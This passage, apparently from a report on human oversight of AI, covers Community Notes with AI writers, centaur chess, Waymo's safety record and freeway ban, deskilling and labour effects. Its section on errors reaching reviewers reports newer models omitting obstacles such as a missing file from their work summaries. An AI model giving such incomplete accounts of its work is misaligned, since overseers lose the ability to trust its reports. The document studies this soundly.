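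Under the cost rule set out earlier, automated tests like these are an excellent check because they take little effort to run. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the job by hand. This is one person's guess, and METR's trials showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. But the comparison that matters for oversight doesn't depend on this estimate, because one person could not have read everything, however much time AI saved.

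A rewrite is also unusually easy to test, because the old program defines the right behaviour and the tests existed before the agents started. A new feature has no older version to compare it with. If the same AI writes both the feature and its tests, a misunderstanding of what users want can get into both, and the tests will still pass. Someone still has to decide what the software should do and whether the tests check for it.

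### Errors that never reach the reviewer

People who cannot read all of an agent's work often rely on the agent's own report, which may leave out problems. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than the previous model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Even a careful reviewer has no reason to look for a missing file if the summary doesn't mention it. OpenAI greatly reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent.

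The full record of an agent's steps often contains the missing information. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, so a person who looked only at the end would see its consequences but not the error itself.

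For this study, a separate copy of Claude read the record of each run, which suggests that an AI can search such records for warning signs at low cost. But Claude knew that every run had failed, which makes clues easier to find than during a run that may be going well.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they use the AI, as Bainbridge feared. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths. Afterwards, doctors performed some colonoscopies with the AI and others without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

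The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, up from 795, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before its introduction. Such tools usually raise detection, so the patients or the working conditions may also have changed, although a real loss of skill could produce the same pattern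 if the AI only partly made up for it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become used to the AI's prompts and searched less actively when it was off, a habit they might quickly unlearn.

In the call-centre study described earlier, by contrast, agents kept some of their gains when the assistant was out of service. A suggested reply can teach a new agent something by showing how to solve a problem, while a box around a growth shows an expert where to look but may not teach them how to search.

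A better test of deskilling would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then have all of them work without it and compare the results. It should also include trainees, since Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies to them.

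## Fact-checking records: people judging AI-written corrections of misinformation

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, is the best-documented case of people judging AI-written corrections. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes. Since September 2025 AI programs have written notes too, but only people can rate them. Raters like the AI's notes at least as much as human ones. But there are too few raters for the number of notes, and a note that raters find helpful is not necessarily true.

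### How X decides which notes to display

X publishes its notes, its ratings and the program that scores them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the central formula. Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the program codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u)·f(n).

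The baseline μ reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful, and i(u) is how much more or less generous user u is than other raters. The program estimates each user's viewpoint, f(u), from their past ratings, and in practice this viewpoint closely follows political leaning. The note's viewpoint is f(n), so the product f(u)·f(n) is high when the two match. The term i(n) is the part of the note's popularity that the other terms don't explain. X shows a note to everyone only if i(n) passes a threshold.

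Suppose μ and i(u) add up to 0.4 for every rater, and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right +1. Everyone on the left rates a note helpful (1) and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful (0). The formula fits these ratings exactly if i(n) is 0.1 and f(n) is −0.5, because the left's rating is then 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and the right's is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. A note that both sides rate helpful gets an i(n) of 0.6. If 80 of the first note's 100 raters are on the left, 80% of them call it helpful, but its i(n) is still 0.1.

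The program also pulls i(n) towards zero unless enough ratings support a higher value, so a good note with few ratings still scores low. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it. A Community Note that nobody reads therefore stays hidden from the public, whereas a Claude Code user who clicks "yes" without reading lets the AI agent's action through.

### The argument for AI writers and human raters

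Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on X's Community Notes team, argue for this division of work. They say people trust Community Notes because of who judges the notes, not who drafts them, so AI can draft them without losing that trust. AI writers are faster and can cover many more posts, including obscure ones. Human writers are better at breaking news, subjects few people know about, and judging how readers will understand a post. If both kinds of note compete for the same ratings, the best notes should win.

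The ratings could also train the AI. A model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the AI writer would learn to produce drafts that all of them like. Li and colleagues warn that an AI trained this way might learn to write notes that are convincing but false. They also expect that a large number of AI notes might overwhelm the raters, and that human writers might lose interest.

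### Whether raters prefer AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI system they built at MIT to write fact-checking notes. From November 2025 to January 2026, it processed posts that X users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote one if it did. The system wrote no note for about 36% of the posts, mostly because they did not seem misleading. Li and Bakker compared the system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

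Politically neutral raters scored the human notes about 0.79 out of 1 on average and the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The AI's lead was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating in 71% of comparisons, preferred the AI's note in 16% and preferred the human's in 13%.

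Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and less often called them biased or speculative. But in ratings that were not fully positive, raters marked the AI note as not needed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI often mistook jokes, satire or personal opinions for factual claims.

X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones. Other studies found the reverse:

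| Study | Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The second row comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. R Street counted 423,915 notes, of which AI had written 7.4%. It uses the results to argue against European-style regulation of content moderation, but the counts come from public data, so anyone can recheck them. The third row comes from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, a University of Washington study by De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026).

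The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study were at a disadvantage because they came late. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median human note therefore collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). Slightly more AI notes also passed the display threshold, though that difference could be due to chance.

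In the other two studies, the AI writers had an advantage because they worked on different posts. They write only about posts that X users have shown some interest in checking. Human writers can comment on any post, and 18% of their notes say that a post is not misleading, a kind of note that AI writers cannot write. Many human notes also warn about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly avoid. The doubled success rate therefore partly reflects the choice of posts. Choosing posts that need a note is a useful skill, but it doesn't show that the AI writes better notes.

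The quality of AI notes also depends on who built the AI writer. Among notes on which raters reached a verdict, the R Street researchers found that 89% of AI notes and 69% of human notes were rated helpful, but the rates for two AI accounts were only 32% and 46%. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an analysis of eight early AI accounts by Columbia University's Tow Center, found similar differences between bots. Overall, raters in that analysis judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones.

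### X's own AI writer

By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of the notes that X displayed, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Indicator described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers, but X itself runs the largest AI writer. Six members of the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

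The writer uses several models in turn:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, using features such as how many people have viewed and shared them.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. The company trained one of them on notes that raters had found helpful.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably not approve. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited source, to check that a picture really comes from where the note says it does.
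4. After raters start judging a note, another model watches the ratings and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

From June 2 to 29, 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes displayed after raters found them helpful, but received 22% of the ratings. It therefore got nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. Early deletion explains some of this, because a deleted note receives no more ratings. But early deletion could also remove a good note whose first raters happened to dislike it.

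Miller and colleagues say the AI's work adds to human work. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. But the AI often wrote first, so some people may have skipped posts because they already had notes. The number of notes X displayed per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's AI writer still produced 52% of them in September 2026, all other writers together produced about 11% fewer than before AI writers arrived. In that case, the AI would have displaced some notes but added many more.

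### When people can correct the draft

Raters can normally only accept or reject an AI note, but Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, lets them improve it. Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides which suggestions to use in the next version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions, covering 10,600 posts, written up to May 5.

About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note, 16% asked for more context and 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok used 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

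The final versions of the notes scored higher on average than the first. De and colleagues found that the most useful suggestions were those that challenged the draft's main claim. Versions that took up such a challenge gained about 0.085 on the note's own term. Comments about X's rules for notes and edits to the wording were associated with gains of about the same size, though those estimates are less certain. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because X revises a note most readily after raters reject it. If the first raters were unusually harsh, the next version would tend to score better even if it was no better written.

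Raters found only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes helpful, far below the rates for notes written by AI or people alone. The figure may count each version of a note separately, but with fewer than two versions per post, this could explain only a small part of the gap. The main cause seems to be a lack of raters. The median Collaborative Note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision needed new raters to replace most of the earlier ones.

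On 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. These posts may have been harder to check or interested fewer people, so the low success rate does not show that collaboration makes notes worse.

### Too few raters

Most notes never get a verdict. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 notes on health posts from X and found that 87.9% never collected enough ratings to get one. In R Street's data, which covered notes of all kinds, 79.5% of human notes and 71.5% of AI notes got no verdict, including some with plenty of ratings but too much disagreement among raters.

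AI makes notes easier to write, but people still have to judge each one, and rating takes volunteers a lot of time. The R Street researchers counted 304 ratings of AI notes for every AI note that X displayed, and 908 ratings of human notes for every human note displayed. At 1.5 minutes per rating, which is their assumption, this comes to about 7.6 hours of volunteer time per displayed AI note and 22.7 hours per displayed human note. On their assumptions, volunteers also spent about 6,900 hours deciding that AI notes were unnecessary.

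The shortage also slows corrections. In the health data, the median wait was 10.4 hours from a post to its first note, and another 7.2 hours from that note to its first verdict. AI can shorten the first wait, but it can shorten the second only by writing notes that win agreement sooner.

Delay matters because a correction works only while people are still sharing the post. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Those studies date from 2024 and 2025, so they mainly measure the effects of notes that people wrote.

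The R Street researchers suggest sending raters first to notes by writers with good records, and adding AI raters whose votes would count for less. They estimate that rating the 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings would give X another 6,193 notes to display, about doubling the number of AI notes shown. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that notes few people rated are as good as the ones that attracted attention. Li and colleagues propose reusing an approved note when the same claim reappears, so that raters don't have to judge it again. They also suggest having one AI criticize a note and another defend it, so that raters can see its weak points faster.

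More raters would not help with every note, because some get plenty of attention and are still not displayed. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false claim spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that users wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them because raters couldn't agree. Requiring agreement keeps partisan notes off the site, but it also blocks true notes that one side dislikes.

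Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, has since built an AI writer for election posts and approves each note before submitting it. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she writes that its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, often succeed, but raters react badly to notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin does not cure cancer. X also limits how many notes an AI account can submit based on its success rate, after subtracting rejected notes. The daily limit is 50 notes at a 10% success rate and 500 at 20%. An AI writer that takes on the most disputed claims can therefore submit fewer notes, which is partly why DiResta's bot expanded into health posts.

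### Helpful is not the same as true

The ratings measure whether people with different views find a note helpful, but a note can be persuasive and polite but still wrong. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check whether 634 health notes that raters had found helpful cited relevant sources and represented them faithfully. About a quarter failed. In 68 notes the source had little to do with the claim, and another 89 misrepresented their source.

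One note replied to a post falsely claiming that the American Heart Association had blamed COVID vaccines for widespread heart disease. The note cited a page from the association about heart disease that did not mention vaccines. Two experts sorted the 89 misrepresentations into claims that the source did not support, misreadings of the source, and conclusions that went further than the source. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This is plausible, but they did not vary how fluent the notes were, and raters may not have opened the links.

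Other evidence is more favourable to the raters. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the notes examined, all about COVID-19 vaccines, were entirely accurate. Both findings can be true, because a note can be accurate even if its source does not support it. The text of the note about the Heart Association would not have misled readers, but the page it linked to gave no evidence for it.

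OpenAI's o3 model searched for its own sources on the 634 posts, and 92% of its notes passed all the same checks, compared with 73% of the human notes. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company and may rate writing like its own more highly. Three people also compared 100 pairs of notes and preferred o3's in 87 of them, but fluent writing could have swayed them too.

Neither result shows what share of the AI-written notes displayed on X are false. To find out, experts would have to check a random sample of them against independent evidence, and none of the field studies did this. This matters more as AI writers get better at pleasing raters, which X trains its own writer to do. Miller and colleagues judge that writer by its ratings, its speed and how many people see its notes, and none of these measures would reveal a persuasive false note.

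The best evidence that raters catch AI errors comes from individual cases. The Tow Center found AI notes, written during Donald Trump's second term, that called him a private citizen or implied that his presidency had ended in 2021. Raters voted against displaying them. These errors were easy to catch because almost every rater knew who the president was. Li and Bakker's evidence is broader but weaker. When raters were not fully satisfied, they marked 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes as incorrect, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures leave out any errors the raters did not notice.

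An error can also do harm before raters finish judging a note. In October 2025 an AI note wrongly dated a recent television clip of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected itself.

Approved notes are not always fact checks, either. Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. Some corrected false claims by politicians, but many gave opinions or unnecessary context.

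### False information from AI itself

When people ask a chatbot a question, they see its answer without raters first having to agree that it is helpful. X users asked Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, to check facts almost 1.4 million times between March and September 2025, according to an estimate by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that Indicator reported.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated about 3,000 of four chatbots' answers about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often poor sourcing, and major accuracy problems in 20%.

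Answers about voting are a more useful test, because there is an official right answer and a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Claude gave voters in one Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones.

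Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers used its developer interface for part of the test. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

Other tests found more errors:

- In early 2024, a study by AI Democracy Projects and Proof News found that five models gave inaccurate election answers more than half the time, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.
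- The think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of answers about Scotland's 2026 election, and nearly half of the answers gave no source, as Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports.
- Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one error in nearly 40% of answers about the 2026 midterms, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, a summary of a Japan Times report.

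The tests used different questions, models and definitions of an error, so they do not show whether chatbots are improving. Counting any mistake in a long answer, as Forum AI did, gives a higher rate than counting only clear errors. In the October test, 5.1% of answers across all question types contained clear factual errors.

Users can't easily catch these errors. Someone who asks for a registration deadline doesn't know it, so they can't tell a wrong date from the right one. Checking the election office's website takes only a minute, less than most human checks, but a voter who believes the answer has no reason to look. A chatbot that always linked to the official page would make checking easier.

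Chatbots handled well-known conspiracy theories better than a new falsehood. The Brennan Center for Justice found that leading chatbots rejected claims of vote-rigging even when users insisted, UA.News reports. But in late October, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false accusation against the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, based on a video that someone had probably altered with AI. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the accusation, the tools cited them instead.

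AI note writers depend on human reporting in the same way, often citing Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes. DiResta found that state and local government websites frequently block automated access, so her bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes what an election official has already said.

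## Records of systems that run without a human check

Chess programs and driverless taxis make decisions without a person approving each one, and both have long public records. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone, but the advantage shrank as programs improved. On city streets, driverless taxis run by the US company Waymo have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. On freeways, they repeatedly drove into construction zones, and California barred them in November 2026.

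### When teams beat the computer

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like. A "centaur" is a player who consults programs but makes the final choice of move. In eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008, centaurs competed against people and against programs playing alone. Although programs were already stronger than any human player, a centaur team consistently took first place, as Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) note in *Modeling the Centaur*.

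Players did not have to be strong to win freestyle chess tournaments, which allow computer help. In June 2005, two American amateurs won one with three computers and four chess programs, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win unaided. The human in a human-computer team, or "centaur", usually contributed by deciding which program to follow when programs disagreed, rather than by judging the position themselves, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

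Tournament wins are weak evidence of what the person added, because a team could also run several programs on several machines. A fair test would give a program playing alone the same equipment. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) similarly point out that evidence that people play better with a computer does not establish synergy.

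*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to rate the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half of the performances with the smallest average errors. They probably found the best move more often but made bigger mistakes when they missed it. Stockfish spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves, much less than the players did, so it may have counted some good moves as errors.

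### How the advantage shrank

A new freestyle tournament in 2014 had 30 players, most of whom played as centaurs. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), by the tournament's director, gives the results, after 18 of the 29 rounds, of games between centaurs and programs playing alone.

| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
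| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs (people playing with the help of chess programs) led, but one of two equally strong sides would lead by at least this much about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. Against one privately built program on powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a centaur team won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, but only two entrants relied entirely on programs, so a centaur was likely to win anyway.

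Nickel lists ways people still helped, such as choosing openings, deciding which positions deserved more analysis and comparing programs. People also lost time, made operating mistakes and misread the analysis. In one game, a centaur missed a winning attack because several programs rated it as a draw. On a test machine, Houdini, a leading program, took 80 minutes to start preferring the winning move, but Stockfish found it in three. The player could have corrected the error by running a different program for a few more minutes, without any chess insight.

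Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated what happens to a human-computer chess team as the computer becomes stronger. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the "manager", picked one. Against a common opponent, Maia alone scored 40% of the available points and a Leela of similar strength scored 35%. With a strong chess program as manager, the team scored 48% to 50%. With a manager trained only on which player tended to do better in which positions, it scored 54%, so knowing the players' strengths helped the manager more than skill at chess did.

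The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. The team beat the first, but not the other two. An idealised manager that could simulate how each choice would turn out still made large gains, because the human-like player occasionally had the better move. The realistic managers could not identify those moves.

As a program's lead over a human player grows, the player's changes to its moves become worse on average. Suppose a player disagrees with a program on 100 moves and is right on 10 of them. If the player insists on 60% of their right moves and 5% of their wrong ones, they make 6 corrections and 4.5 wrong overrides, a small net gain. If the program improves until the player is right on only one of 100 disagreements, the same rates of insisting produce 0.6 corrections and about 5 wrong overrides. The player should then accept the program's moves, even though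 they are no less skilled than before.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about a move and may use programs, so a person has the best possible chance to improve on the program's play. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how that chance disappeared. In a 2017 game, Edwards beat the Russian champion with an opening move that people and programs had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. A few years later he won the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win. Edwards attributes the change to neural-network programs, which had become much stronger in the previous two years.

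Both sides in these games use programs, so the results do not compare a team with a program playing alone. The draws could mean that people no longer contribute anything, or that both sides play too well for a useful contribution to win the game. They do not show that people make the programs' play worse.

Software has also taken over the job of choosing between programs. Marginal Revolution quotes a report on a DeepMind system that combines up to ten chess-playing AIs and switches to another when one gets stuck. The system played better than DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero did alone.

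avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the writer Gwern's estimate that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go. A commenter objected that games with limited options and no hidden information are a poor guide to other work. Gwern replied that people who had used centaurs as a model for the future of work should then not have generalised from chess either.

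The objection matters most where people know things the AI does not. In chess, the player and the program have the same information, but the child welfare workers described earlier could open records that contradicted the tool's score. Extra information does not guarantee a better decision, though. Most of the bail judges had it too and still did worse than the algorithm.

### Supervising a car that steers itself

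A person can drive a car, supervise software that drives it, or leave the driving entirely to software. On the industry's automation scale, systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2, which means a person must stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 and drive themselves without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

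In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund, warns that supervising Level 2 systems is monotonous, which tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Bainbridge described the same problems in control rooms, but a driver has far less time to recover. If a driver at 65 miles an hour takes three seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer, the car travels nearly 90 metres in that time.

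Supervising a self-driving car becomes more monotonous as the software improves. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a supervisor would work about 60,000 hours between such crashes, or roughly 30 years full-time. A supervisor could prevent only some of these crashes, because other drivers caused some of them.

The IIHS study cannot show whether a supervised car is safer than a driverless one. Of 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened while a person was supervising the software. But US rules do not require companies to report how many miles they drive, supervised or driverless, and Waymo volunteers only its driverless mileage.

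### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has published its own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas, up to June 2026. It compares its record with estimates of what average local drivers would have done over the same distance.

| Type of crash, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
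| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row compares about three Waymo crashes with 58 expected from human drivers. All three rows include crashes regardless of fault. Intersection collisions between vehicles made up the largest part of the difference in injury crashes (15 against 404 expected). Front-to-rear collisions had the smallest percentage reduction (88 against 169 expected).

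Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash reports and traffic data for the counties where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo did not correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer on those measures than they are.

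The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, so it shows how Waymo compares with average driving, not with a sober professional. The second comparison is more relevant to a taxi company deciding whether to keep its drivers, but Waymo says no public data on taxi drivers would allow it. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

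Researchers at IIHS found a similar reduction by leaving out minor incidents that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported, rather than raising the human crash rate. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The reduction in all reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

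Both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo files with federal regulators, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. However, the institute considers the reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped.

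### The freeway ban

Waymo began running driverless cars on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It paused the service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled about 3,800 vehicles, and its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Freeway rides resumed in July.

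On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets but kept running on city streets. It said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

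Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

All of this is consistent with the crash figures, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and driving past construction workers without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, as the three in Burlingame did, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary more. A fleet can therefore have a good average record and still risk one fault harming many people. Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, although the November incidents happened after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

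### Help from remote staff

Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can get help from people. When the software cannot interpret a situation, such as a blocked lane, the car can send a question to remote staff, who look at what its cameras show and suggest what to do. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes. This is deferral, because staff see only the cases that the software hands over.

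It therefore has the usual weakness of deferral. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, that error won't trigger a request for help. Keeping the cars off freeways is a cruder kind of deferral, but it avoids this problem because it leaves all freeway trips to human drivers without relying on the software to recognise difficult moments.

### What made removing the person workable

Chess was an easy case for automation because programs play huge numbers of games under identical rules, every game has a clear result, and a loss hurts nobody. Driving on city streets has similar advantages, but driving through freeway construction zones mostly lacks them.

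| Feature | City streets | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable cases | Over 271 million miles, with about 180 injury crashes | More than a dozen known incursions before the June recall |
| Measurable outcomes | Companies must report crashes to regulators | Entering a closure without a collision does not appear in crash rates |
| Limits on where the system operates | Waymo maps the roads first | A closure can appear on a road that was open the day before |
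| A safe way to stop | A car can usually pull over | Stopping in a fast lane can cause a crash |

Stopping can cause trouble in cities too: CBS News reports that Waymo cars shut down in San Francisco during a power outage.

Before it lifts the ban, the California regulator wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. As in the insurance example, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel who can step in if a car makes a mistake.

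## Labour data and surveys on replacing or augmenting workers

Some economists want employers to augment workers even where an AI works best alone, as chess programs now do, because people whom a company needs can bargain for a share of its gains. US payroll data partly support this argument. Employment of young workers has fallen behind in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, though economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Augmentation doesn't protect everyone, because a company whose experienced staff do more with AI may hire fewer beginners.

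### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that researchers and companies put too much effort into machines that imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a human's. The argument has four premises:

1. AI that copies what workers do makes them easier to replace, which lowers the market value of their work.
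2. Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power over pay and in politics.
3. AI that lets people do new things keeps them necessary, and creates more value than cheaper versions of existing work.
4. Researchers, companies and governments have stronger incentives to automate than is good for society.

Brynjolfsson concludes that governments should remove the extra incentives to automate, not slow the technology down.

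Workers' bargaining power depends partly on who owns useful knowledge. A technician who alone knows how to repair a factory's machines can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions. If the company puts that knowledge into software, it no longer needs the technician. A government could tax the profits and distribute the money, but Brynjolfsson thinks people whose work is no longer needed would have little power to keep the payments coming.

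The claim that augmentation creates more value is based on a historical argument. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and carts, but no modern medicine. This argument compares automating old tasks with helping people do new ones, and leaves out AI that does new things alone. For example, OpenAI's models proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991.

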